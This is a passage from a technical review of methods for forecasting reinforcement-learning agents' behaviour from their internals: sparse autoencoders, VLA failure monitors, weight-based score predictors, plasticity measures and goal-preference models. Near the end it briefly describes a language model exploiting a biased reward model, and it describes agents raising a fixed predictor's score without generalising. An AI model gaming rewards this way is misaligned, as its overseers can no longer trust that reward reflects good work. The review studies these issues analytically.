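The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises active features. In the example, both combinations of objects reconstruct (-1, 0) perfectly, but the penalty is $2\lambda$ for one saw and one wall and $5\lambda$ for the other combination. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ strongest features.

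The matrix factorisation in the CoinRun study compressed 32 channels into 16 directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has activations. For OpenVLA, a robot policy, Ahmed and colleagues used 16,384 features for a layer of 4,096 activations. On one group of tasks, about 50 features were active at a time. The autoencoder's reconstruction missed 19.5% of the variance in the activations on the frames used for fitting and 22.3% when episodes began from new positions. Someone who looks only at the features cannot see what the policy does with the missing part.

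### An agent that tests a hidden rule

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules. The board starts with nine objects. At each step the agent assigns one of them to one of four buckets. If the move fits a hidden rule, the game accepts it and removes the object. If not, the object stays and the agent learns only that the game rejected the move. Each episode uses one of two rules:

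| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The agent is a small transformer that receives the board and up to eight earlier rounds. It first learned to make valid moves by copying a scripted program, then trained with reinforcement learning for 10,000 episodes. Because the rules differ for every shape, one move is enough to tell them apart. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, the agent tries rule 2 and switches to rule 1 if the game rejects the move.

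They trained the autoencoder on activations from the points where the agent chooses an object and a bucket, and added a third term to the loss:

$$\lVert \hat{h} - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert G(z) - \ell \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $z$ for the features and $\ell$ for the agent's action scores. $G$ is the auxiliary action head, which predicts those scores from the features. Its term in the loss has weight $\alpha = 0.1$ and favours features that matter to the action, even if they account for little of the activations. It is therefore less surprising that some features match the bucket the agent chooses.

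To compare features with human concepts, the researchers calculated each feature's precision, the share of its activations on which the concept was true. For each concept, they grouped the features with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured recall, the share of the concept's decisions on which at least one of them was active. Average recall was 78.5% for the four shapes and 100% for the four buckets. But the groups were less precise than their individual features, at 72.2% for shapes and 51.3% for buckets, because the features' false activations fell on different decisions and added up. If each bucket receives about a quarter of the moves, a group with 100% recall and 51.3% precision is active on about half of all moves.

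Some individual features are easier to interpret. One is active when the agent begins an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing rule 2. Another is active when the agent sends a square to bucket 2 after settling on rule 1.

These features add little to a forecast in this game, because anyone who had watched a few episodes could predict that the agent would try rule 2 and switch after a rejection. Tan and colleagues did not alter the features to see whether the agent's moves changed, and they tested only the two training rules. A third rule that rejected both familiar mappings would be a better test, because the agent's past behaviour would not show what it does after two rejections, while the features might at least show which mapping it was following.

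### Naming the features of a robot policy

Much of the recent work on failures concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which control robot arms. A VLA receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate the movements in expert demonstrations (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*).

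These policies learned mainly by imitation rather than from reward, so the results apply to reinforcement learning agents only by analogy. A sparse autoencoder can analyse either kind of network, but what it finds may differ. A policy trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show very unusual activations once it makes a mistake. An agent trained by reinforcement has made many mistakes during training, so its activations might change less.

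Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND, for Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis. They tested it on three VLAs: OpenVLA, $\pi_{0.5}$ and LingBot-VLA. It names features as follows:

1. A VLA divides its input and output into tokens, such as patches of the image, words of the instruction and parts of the coming action. MIND fits a sparse autoencoder to the activations at each token separately.
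2. The researchers fix a list of concepts before looking at any feature. State concepts describe the scene, such as "the bowl is grasped". Decision concepts describe the next action, such as "the gripper closes next".
3. A feature can receive a concept as its name if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05 and it has been active at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, MIND picks the one with the highest recall.
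4. The name holds only if the feature passes the same limits on held-out episodes. It must also be active in at least five of them, with no episode supplying more than half of the cases.

Suppose the gripper is about to close 1,000 times, and a feature is active in 190 of those cases and 10 others. Its precision is 0.95 and its recall is 0.19, so it qualifies. The minimum recall is so low that a feature can miss 95% of the cases where a concept is true and still be named after it. An active feature is therefore good evidence that its concept is true, but an inactive one is weak evidence that the concept is false.

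For OpenVLA, the researchers used three groups of ten simulated tasks from the benchmark LIBERO. They held back eight of the 20 starting positions and one task in each group. Both decision and state features kept their names on the unseen task. At the new starting positions, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept theirs, depending on the group. When the researchers applied the same rule to the policy's own neurons, or to features from an untrained copy of OpenVLA, none of them kept a name.

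They also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a physical arm, which put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot in one task and stacked cups in the other. At the last token of the instruction, 28 features kept their labels in the stove task, covering 14 concepts, and 12 kept theirs in the cup task, covering 6. No single raw activation met the same standard at that token. These held-out tests used only five attempts per task.

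The autoencoders have a smaller advantage over raw activations in the part of a VLA that generates movements. When LingBot-VLA lifted a pot, the autoencoders yielded 28 or 29 decision concepts, depending on their random starting weights, and raw activations yielded 25. The difference was larger for state concepts, with 9 or 10 compared with 4.

### Clamping the decision features

A feature might be active before every leftward movement without causing any of them. Ahmed and colleagues tested for causation by clamping a feature, or holding it at a fixed value while the robot moves. They set this value to 1.5 times the highest the feature had reached during fitting, and ran OpenVLA on the unseen tasks from six to eight starting positions per group.

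For twelve of the fourteen motion concepts, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. For those twelve, clamping other features or pushing the activations in a random direction never raised the share by more than 0.08. For the other two concepts, both downward movements, clamping one feature raised the share from 0.34 to 0.68 and from 0.35 to 0.54.

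On $\pi_{0.5}$, the clamp had the opposite effect. Clamping a feature named for movement along the positive x-axis lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06. The name was accurate in ordinary episodes, since the feature was active when the arm was about to move that way. But in the activations, the direction that best predicts the movement points slightly against the direction that causes it. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal in probes trained with labels, so the autoencoder is not the cause. A forecaster can still use the feature to predict where the arm will move next, but would get the sign wrong when predicting the effect of an edit.

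### An alarm that can be traced to its causes

While the robot works, MIND keeps five numbers for each named feature: whether it is active now, how often it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it switched on or off over the last 16. These numbers form a list $z_t$, and the alarm score is a weighted sum, $s_t = w \cdot z_t + w_0$. The researchers fit the weights to distinguish frames in successful episodes from frames in failed episodes that come after the failure began. The alarm sounds when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The researchers set this threshold so that about 5% of the successful episodes used for fitting would trigger the alarm.

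Because the score is a sum, it splits exactly into one term per number:

$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

The bars mark averages over successful frames. Suppose the feature for "bowl grasped" is normally active in 60% of the last 64 frames, and this fraction has a weight of -2. If the feature was active in none of those frames, it adds $-2 \times (0 - 0.6) = 1.2$ to the score. MIND adds up the terms for each concept and reports the largest total. In one failed attempt, the policy chose to close the gripper, but no grasp feature became active.

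The researchers compared this monitor with one that uses all the activations. They measured both by AUROC, the probability that a failed episode receives a higher score than a successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The figures in brackets are the share of successful episodes with a false alarm.

| Policy and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
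| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, physical robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, physical robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

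The simulated result for $\pi_{0.5}$ is a tie. It comes from 77 failures and 88 successes, so half the false alarms means about three instead of five. The monitor also used a decision-tree model on these tasks instead of the weighted sum, so the exact split into terms does not apply to the score of 0.991. Still, the named features performed almost as well as the full activations.

On the physical robot, neither monitor did clearly better than guessing. The best of several variants fixed in advance reached 0.84 on the stove task, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm in eight successes, but choosing the best variant after seeing the results inflates its score. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to short recordings. The operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% for OpenVLA. The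 small number of attempts seems to matter less, because monitors fitted to equally few OpenVLA episodes still reached a median of 0.86 or more.

Knowing which features raised the alarm is of limited help in diagnosing a failure. A language model wrote short diagnoses from MIND's records, and the type of failure was correct in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and 3 of 8 cases on the stove task. Some features for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped it. Recall also has a low limit, so a missing "bowl grasped" feature does not show that the policy failed to detect a grasp.

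### Are most features memorised?

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They classed features as general if they respond to the same kind of event in many episodes, and as memorised if they respond to one scene or a few similar ones. In $\pi_{0.5}$, about 11% of features (719 of 6,649) were general after training on DROID, a varied collection of real robot recordings, and 2.6% (188 of 7,175) after training on LIBERO. In OpenVLA, only 0.4% (42 of 9,389) were general.

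The general features did affect behaviour. When Swann and colleagues strengthened one that is normally active just before a grasp, the robot hovered above the object without picking it up. Strengthening a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. They tested each feature in three tasks.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes from the procedure. Swann and colleagues averaged all the tokens of a frame into one vector before fitting the autoencoder. Most tokens are image patches, so the average says much about the scene and little about the coming action. A person then labelled 30 features by hand, and a logistic regression extended these labels to all the others. For LIBERO it was

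$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $o$ is how many times the feature switches on per episode in which it appears, $c$ the share of episodes in which it appears, $a$ its typical peak strength and $r$ the share of the episode for which it stays on.

This formula penalises features that switch on only once per episode. Even if such a feature appeared in every episode, its probability of being general would be only about 38%, unless it was unusually strong. Swann and colleagues report one such feature, for the arm's starting position, which appears in 73% of episodes but is classed as memorised because the formula gives it a 27% probability of being general. A feature for grasping lids was also classed as memorised, although it responded to metal, glass, paper and plastic lids in different scenes. Swann and colleagues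 acknowledge that their counts are probably too low and recommend using them mainly to compare models.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, provide independent evidence that averaging discards information that at least one policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, needs. They replaced a policy's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot succeeded in 81% of episodes when the autoencoder treated each token separately, but in 3% when it used an average. OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, fell from 80% to 7%, though a different way of inserting the reconstruction removed this drop. Three other policies did at least as well with averages. However, Grant and colleagues averaged action tokens, while Swann and colleagues averaged mostly image patches.

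MIND's results do not show that most features are general either. In any group of tasks, at most 59 of OpenVLA's 16,384 features (0.4%) kept their names at new starting positions. This share is no higher than the one Swann and colleagues classed as general, although the number of features is larger for a single layer. The remaining features may respond to things missing from the list of concepts, so they are not necessarily memorised. The list also favours general features, because every task involves moving the arm and closing the gripper.

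The two groups also define a general feature differently. Swann and colleagues require it to appear widely in the training data, while Ahmed and colleagues require its name to remain accurate in new episodes. The lid feature could easily meet only the second standard. A forecaster needs that one, because a feature that reliably signals a lid grasp is useful even if few tasks involve lids.

### From an alarm to a forecast

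MIND raises its alarms during an episode, usually after the failure has begun, so they don't help someone decide whether to let the robot start. On OpenVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ in simulation, the median delay was between 10 and 28 steps. The failure is taken to start the last time the robot drops the object, or at the step by which 90% of successful episodes have reached a stage that the failed one never reaches, whichever comes first. An alarm 10 steps later can still be useful. On the stove task, the best monitor typically sounded two seconds before the operator stopped the arm.

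The LingBot-VLA tests are closer to forecasting, because the monitors used only the first six or eight frames of each episode. In the pot task, 58 of the 91 failures happened after both arms had grasped the pot, so they had not yet occurred when the monitor scored the episode. The monitor's AUROC on this task was 0.58, barely better than guessing. It was higher on the bell task, at 0.72, but the arm was already falling short of the bell in the opening frames.

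Ahmed and colleagues also did not compare MIND with a monitor that tracks only the robot and the objects. They did test a simple rule that raises an alarm when an attempt takes longer than 95% of successful ones, but it was much slower, with a median delay of 49 to 158 steps. A stronger behavioural baseline would use the positions of the gripper and the bowl, which the simulator already provides. The results show that named features can replace the full activations, but without this baseline they do not show that monitoring the policy's internals works better than monitoring the robot's behaviour.

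The simulated $\pi_{0.5}$ tasks could be used to test forecasting properly. Ahmed and colleagues made the policy fail by moving objects up to 13 cm and rotating them up to 45 degrees. A forecaster could predict each episode's outcome from its first frame, once using only these shifts and rotations and once using the features as well. If the features improved the predictions on new layouts, they would contain information about failure beyond what the layout provides.

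Swann and colleagues suggest forecasting earlier, before anyone runs the policy in a new setting. If features become less general during training, the policy may be relying more on memorised scenes. At four points in the training of $\pi_{0.5}$, the features' median probability of being general was 0.190, 0.181, 0.179 and 0.181. It was 0.206 in a version trained with a technique designed to preserve general abilities. These differences are small, and the researchers did not check whether they matched the policies' success in new scenes.

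## Forecasting generalisation from weights or from training history

To test whether a measurement such as the generality of a policy's features predicts success in new scenes, a forecaster needs many trained agents whose behaviour in new situations is already known. The forecaster can fit a rule to most of them and test it on the rest. Two studies have done this. One predicts an agent's average score from its weights, and the other uses the goals an agent trained on, rather than its network, to predict which object it will seek.

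### Predicting a score from the weights

In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO on two games, Minigrid SimpleCrossing and CoinRun. In SimpleCrossing, walls divide a small grid into three areas, and the agent has to pass through an opening in each wall to reach a goal. The researchers trained each agent on one level for 2 million steps, then ran it on 1,000 new ones. They used only one training level to get a wide range of scores, including from agents that do not generalise at all. The game has few distinct levels, so they added random noise to the observations to make the test levels new. In CoinRun, they trained 3,000 agents, each on 20 levels for 150,000 steps, and ran each agent on 500 new levels.

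An agent's generalisation score is its average reward on the new levels, with a maximum of 1 in Minigrid and 10 in CoinRun. The generalisation gap is its average reward on the training levels minus its average reward on the new ones. An agent that scores 5 on new levels has the same generalisation score whether it scores 5 or 9 on training levels, but its gap is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second.

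The agents are small, fully connected networks with three layers, meaning that every output of a layer depends on all of that layer's inputs. The researchers tried two ways of predicting the score from the weights. The first joins the weights of all three layers into a single array and trains a convolutional network, which slides filters across the array as it would across an image, to predict the score. The second computes seven statistics for each layer's weights: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum, median and two quartiles. Of these 21 numbers, the researchers kept the ones that correlated best with the score, 11 for Minigrid and 9 for CoinRun, and trained a small fully connected network to predict the score from them.

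The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores on test agents.

| Predictor | Minigrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on all weights | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Fully connected network on layer statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

Predictions from the layer statistics account for 78% of the variance in scores in Minigrid and 32% in CoinRun (the squared correlations).

The order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary, unlike the order of pixels in a picture. If two units swap places and keep their connections, the array of weights changes but the network computes the same policy. The layer statistics stay the same, which may be why they worked better in CoinRun. But they also stay the same if all the weights within each layer are randomly shuffled, which would ruin the policy, so the predictor would give the ruined agent the same score as the original. The predictor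 has therefore learned a pattern that accompanies high scores among agents trained in this particular way, and the pattern may not hold for other agents.

### Simpler forecasts for comparison

Moulin and colleagues do not report how well an agent's training reward predicts its score on new levels. Training reward might be a good predictor in CoinRun, because their agents trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 200 million for those of Langosco and colleagues. Their agents therefore probably differ from one another mainly in how much they have learned, and an agent that has learned more should score higher on both training levels and new ones. This would not be true of fully trained agents, as Cobbe and colleagues showed.

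In Minigrid, training reward might be a weaker predictor of generalisation, because an agent that practises one level for 2 million steps has a good chance of mastering it. But if agents trained on different levels, the choice of level could matter a great deal, since some levels may produce more general habits than others. The weights may reveal which level an agent trained on, and because there are few distinct levels, a predictor could get a high correlation just by recognising them. Anyone who knew the training level could make the same forecast without the weights, by looking up how other agents trained on it had scored.

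Running the agent on a few new levels is another simple alternative. Suppose CoinRun agents complete 50% of new levels on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between agents. An agent's success rate on 12 new levels would then correlate at about 0.58 with its true success rate, slightly higher than the best predictor achieved. Moulin and colleagues point out that their method saves the computing needed to run every agent on new levels, but they first had to run 3,000 CoinRun agents on 500 levels each, or 1.5 million levels in total, to get the predictor's training scores.

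An average score also leaves out most of what a forecaster wants to know. A CoinRun agent that scores 5 out of 10 might fall into every wide chasm, or it might fail at random. The coin is at the end of the new levels too, so even a perfect prediction of the score would not show whether the agent will run past a coin placed elsewhere.

### Adding the predictor to the training loss

Moulin and colleagues also used the predictor to train better agents. If $G(\theta)$ is the predicted score for an agent with weights $\theta$, they minimised

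$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) - c\,G(\theta)$$

so each update tries to raise the predicted score as well as the reward. They used the predictor based on layer statistics and kept its own weights fixed, because training could otherwise have lowered the loss by changing the predictor. They set $c$ to 0.5 after trying values between 0 and 2 and choosing the one that improved generalisation scores the most. In both games, they trained 30 agents with the usual loss and 30 with the new one for a million steps. The average score on new levels was higher with the new loss throughout training.

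These averages come from real levels, so they are evidence that the agents improved. They do not show that the predictor's information about generalisation caused the improvement. The extra term pushes the weights toward a certain size and spread, and many penalties on weights are known to help networks generalise. To check, one could train a second predictor on the same agents with their scores shuffled, add it to the loss in the same way, and see whether the agents improve as much.

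A fixed predictor can also become inaccurate when agents are trained to raise its predictions. It learned from agents trained with ordinary PPO, whereas the new loss favours any weights that produce a high predicted score. The largest weight in a layer is a single number out of thousands, so an update could raise the predicted score by changing one weight while hardly affecting what the agent does. A larger $c$ favours such changes more strongly. Once the predicted score is part of the loss, a high prediction is no longer good evidence that an agent generalises, so developers still have to test the agent on new levels.

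### Effective rank and dormant neurons

Other researchers summarise a network's activations in a single number. Most of these measures come from research on plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning when its task or data change.

Effective rank estimates how many independent patterns the last hidden layer uses. Let $\Phi$ be a table of activations with one row per frame and one column per unit. A standard decomposition splits it into independent patterns, whose strengths are its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ The effective rank is the smallest $k$ for which

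$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j} \ge 1 - \delta$$

with $\delta$ usually set to 0.01. If the singular values are 90, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2.

Dormant neurons are units that are hardly ever active. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the idea. It compares a unit's average activation with the average for its layer:

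$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. With a threshold of 0.025, a unit is dormant if its average activation is at most 2.5% of the layer's average. A dead unit outputs zero for every input. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such measures as correlates of an agent's capacity to learn, but does not claim that they cause it.

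Early work found that agents tend to perform worse when their effective rank falls. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) tested this link in agents that learn from a fixed record of play. Among Atari agents trained with one algorithm and similar settings, those with a higher rank earned more reward, but the relationship disappeared and almost reversed when the study included a wider range of settings and models. A very low rank, however, is a reliable sign that an agent has failed to learn enough by the end of training, according to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

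Gulcehre and colleagues also used the measures to choose the best learning rate for an agent without running it. Effective rank was the better guide after 2 million updates, but the number of dead units was better after 20 million. They concluded that neither is reliable unless the other settings are held constant.

One of their experiments did test unseen situations, by shifting or rescaling the images in six Atari games. It compared deep Q-networks with networks trained to imitate the recorded play. The Q-networks kept more of their score, even though their effective rank was much lower. The two groups learned by different methods, so the result does not show that a low rank helps, but it is a counterexample to the idea that agents with a higher rank cope better with change.

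The best evidence that dead units predict generalisation comes from *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024). Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents in a grid world where blue jewels earn a reward and red ones a penalty. Training had ten rounds, and between rounds they replaced the levels, added more, or scrambled the image. They then used five measures of the network to predict how much the agent's reward had changed between the first round and the last. For reward on training levels, the size of the weights was a significant predictor and the number of dead units was not. For reward on new levels, the number of dead units was significant and the size of the weights was not, and agents with more dead units did worse. However, the regressions used five measures to explain only 27 data points. Juliani and Ash also measured the networks and the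 rewards at the same time, at the end of training, so they were not forecasting a later result.

### Training 298 agents to prefer different objects

Predicting which goal an agent will pursue requires a different kind of experiment. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in 8 by 8 mazes. The object has a colour (red, blue or black) and a shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring), which makes 12 possible goals. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. Episodes last at most 200 steps.

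The researchers trained some agents on one goal for 3 million steps, and others on one goal and then a second, for 3 million steps each. In mazes with no other objects, they trained 12 agents on one goal and 96 on two. They also trained agents with a distractor, an object that has no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298.

The researchers tested every agent in mazes with two objects. The test objects included a fourth colour, green, and two shapes absent from training, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes per pair, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first or reached neither. Training on one goal at a time does not determine what an agent should do with two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been inconsistent.

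To find out, they gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent prefers object $A$ to object $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}$$

No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds, and black diamonds to red crosses. The researchers fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores identified the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were mostly consistent. However, this is a forecast from behaviour, because it requires watching the same agent choose between about 200 other pairs.

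Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls are also black. But the relative influence of shape and colour varied between goals. An agent trained on red crosses mainly followed the shape, while one trained on red diamonds mainly followed the colour. Colour also had more influence in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues with the yellow gem and the red line. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that shape will matter more.

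### A model of how preferences form

Brown and Young then tried to predict the choices from the training goals alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with 10 numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. Let $w$ be these numbers and let $\phi$ be a list with a 1 for each feature an object has and a 0 for every other feature. The object's value is

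$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

The saliency matrix $S$ sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the model predicts

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object, which has a value of 0.

During a training stage, the model adjusts $w$ to increase $p + \tau h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal. The entropy $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half, so this term keeps the model from becoming certain of success. Without a distractor, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If $w_0$ stands for the numbers at the start of the stage, they end at

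$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi$$

This is a geometric projection, in which training moves the agent from its starting settings to the closest ones that give the goal the target value. An agent that already values part of the new goal therefore changes little.

In a simplified version, every feature is equally salient and none affects another ($S$ is the identity matrix), all values start at zero, and the target value is 4. An agent trains first on a red cross and then on a black cross.

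| Stage | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After the black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In the first stage, the red cross's value has to rise from 0 to 4, so red and cross gain 2 each. The black cross starts the second stage with a value of 2 because it is a cross. Its value has to rise by only 2 more, so black and cross gain 1 each. Red is absent from this stage and keeps its value.

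Now the agent meets a red ring and a black ring. It has never trained on rings, so their shape adds nothing, and their values are 2 and 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the probabilities are

$$\frac{7.39}{11.11} \approx 67\%, \qquad \frac{2.72}{11.11} \approx 24\%, \qquad \frac{1}{11.11} \approx 9\%$$

for the red ring, the black ring and neither. The model expects the agent to prefer red, although it trained on black last. A forecaster who considered only the last goal would give black a value of 2 and red a value of 0, and would expect the agent to choose the black ring 79% of the time.

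Brown and Young saw this pattern in their agents. Preferences from the first stage persisted, and when the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a tone already signals food, an animal learns little about a light that later appears with the tone.

The researchers fit the full model's 57 parameters ($S$, $\tau$ and the starting value) to the agents' choices. The fitted matrix shows how unequal the features are. If the values started at zero, training on a red cross would give about a third of the goal's value to red and two thirds to the cross shape. For a black cross, black would get only 13%.

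### How accurate are the forecasts?

The table compares the full model with simpler or altered ones. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, with 0 being perfect. For the first column of losses, the researchers held back a quarter of the training sequences at a time. For the second, they fitted the models only on agents with one training stage and predicted those with two. The last column shows how often each model, when fitted on all the agents, identified the preferred object, excluding near-ties.

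| Model | Loss, held-out sequences | Loss, from one stage to two | Preferred object correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.71% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.10% |
| Adds combinations of features | 0.164 | 0.201 | 85.61% |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 | 84.16% |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.28% |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

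The first stage clearly matters, since the model that ignores it does much worse. The order of the stages matters less. On held-out sequences, Brown and Young's model beats the version that ignores order by about 0.002, which is smaller than the standard error of either result. One reason is that, in the simplified model above, order matters only if the two goals share exactly one feature, which is true of 40 of the 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors. Brown and Young's model has a larger advantage in the second column, where the models' training data included no two-stage agents. This test is more demanding, and it is relevant to developers, who may want to know what an extra stage of training will do before trying it.

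The 87.71% is probably not comparable with the 89.73% from watching each agent, because the Elo scores predicted only which of two objects the agent prefers. When Brown and Young tested their model on the same kind of choice, leaving out episodes in which the agent reached neither object, its accuracy was 79.03%.

The forecasts also depend on a lot of earlier testing, because the researchers fitted $S$ to the choices of many agents in the same 276 types of maze. They held out some training sequences but no objects, so the results do not show whether the model could predict how agents respond to a shape that no earlier agent had met in a test. All the agents had the same architecture and were trained with PPO for at most two stages. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. An agent that seeks red crosses but neither red rings nor blue crosses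 would break this assumption.

An agent's training history includes what it explored as well as the goals it was given. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared agents in 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, many of them with random disturbances. Agents trained without the disturbances sometimes scored higher in the disturbed game than agents trained in it. They did as well or better when both groups had tried similar actions in similar states, and worse when they had missed states and actions that the other group had tried. Most of these agents used tables of values instead of neural networks, but the same problem could affect forecasts about networks, because two agents trained on the same tasks may have explored quite different states and actions.

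### What internals could add

Brown and Young's model gives the same forecast for any two agents with the same sequence of goals. If chance during training led one to rely on colour and the other on shape, telling them apart would require information about the individual agents. Brown and Young trained each agent from a single random seed, so they could not measure how common such differences are.

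Their results put a limit on how much this information could help. The model's loss on the full set of agents is 0.151. Fitting a separate value to every object for every agent, directly from that agent's choices, lowers the loss to 0.092. If each object has one fixed value per agent, information from inside the network could therefore remove at most about 40% of the loss.

Predictions might improve further if the model let an object's value depend on its location. Brown and Young averaged over 100 mazes for each pair of objects, but in the cheese maze, using just three distances improved predictions of a single agent's choice. Such a model could combine an agent's general preferences with the layout of a particular maze.

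Measuring activations might also reduce the testing needed. If a network responds much more strongly to a change of shape than to a change of colour, it may also learn to value shapes faster than colours. Researchers could try to estimate the saliency matrix from such responses instead of from the choices of hundreds of agents. Nobody has shown that this works, and the cheese maze is a reason for caution, because the network detected the cheese even when the agent went elsewhere.

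Brown and Young's setup would allow a fair test of both ideas. They have published their code and data, so other researchers could train the same kinds of agents, with several random seeds for each sequence of goals. They could record each agent's activations only in its training mazes, add them to the predictive model, and predict the agent's choices in the two-object mazes before running it there. If the model's loss on held-out agents fell, the activations would contain information about an agent's choices that its list of goals does not.

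## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most interpretability research and tools concern language models, which developers now routinely train with reinforcement learning. Language models are therefore a likely place to find out whether researchers can predict behaviour from internals.

### What differs from a game

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the probability of each possible token. An episode is one answer, and the reward usually comes only at the end.

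A CoinRun agent starts reinforcement learning with random weights, whereas a language model has already learned to predict huge amounts of text. This pretraining enables it to write, calculate and imitate many kinds of author, so its response to an unfamiliar request depends on pretraining as well as on the reward. Pretraining also lets researchers compare the model before and after reinforcement learning.

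The reward is also less reliable than in a game, where it is computed from fixed rules. For a language model, it often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers to predict which one they would prefer. If the reward model is biased, for example toward answers that end with a film recommendation, exploiting the bias can earn more reward than answering well. In CoinRun, by contrast, running right earned the same reward as getting the coin. For maths and programming, developers can instead use a checker that compares the answer with the correct one or runs the code.

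A popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works much like PPO but has no value function. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of answer $i$ depends on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. If two are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. GRPO can therefore reinforce only answers that the model already gives some of the time.

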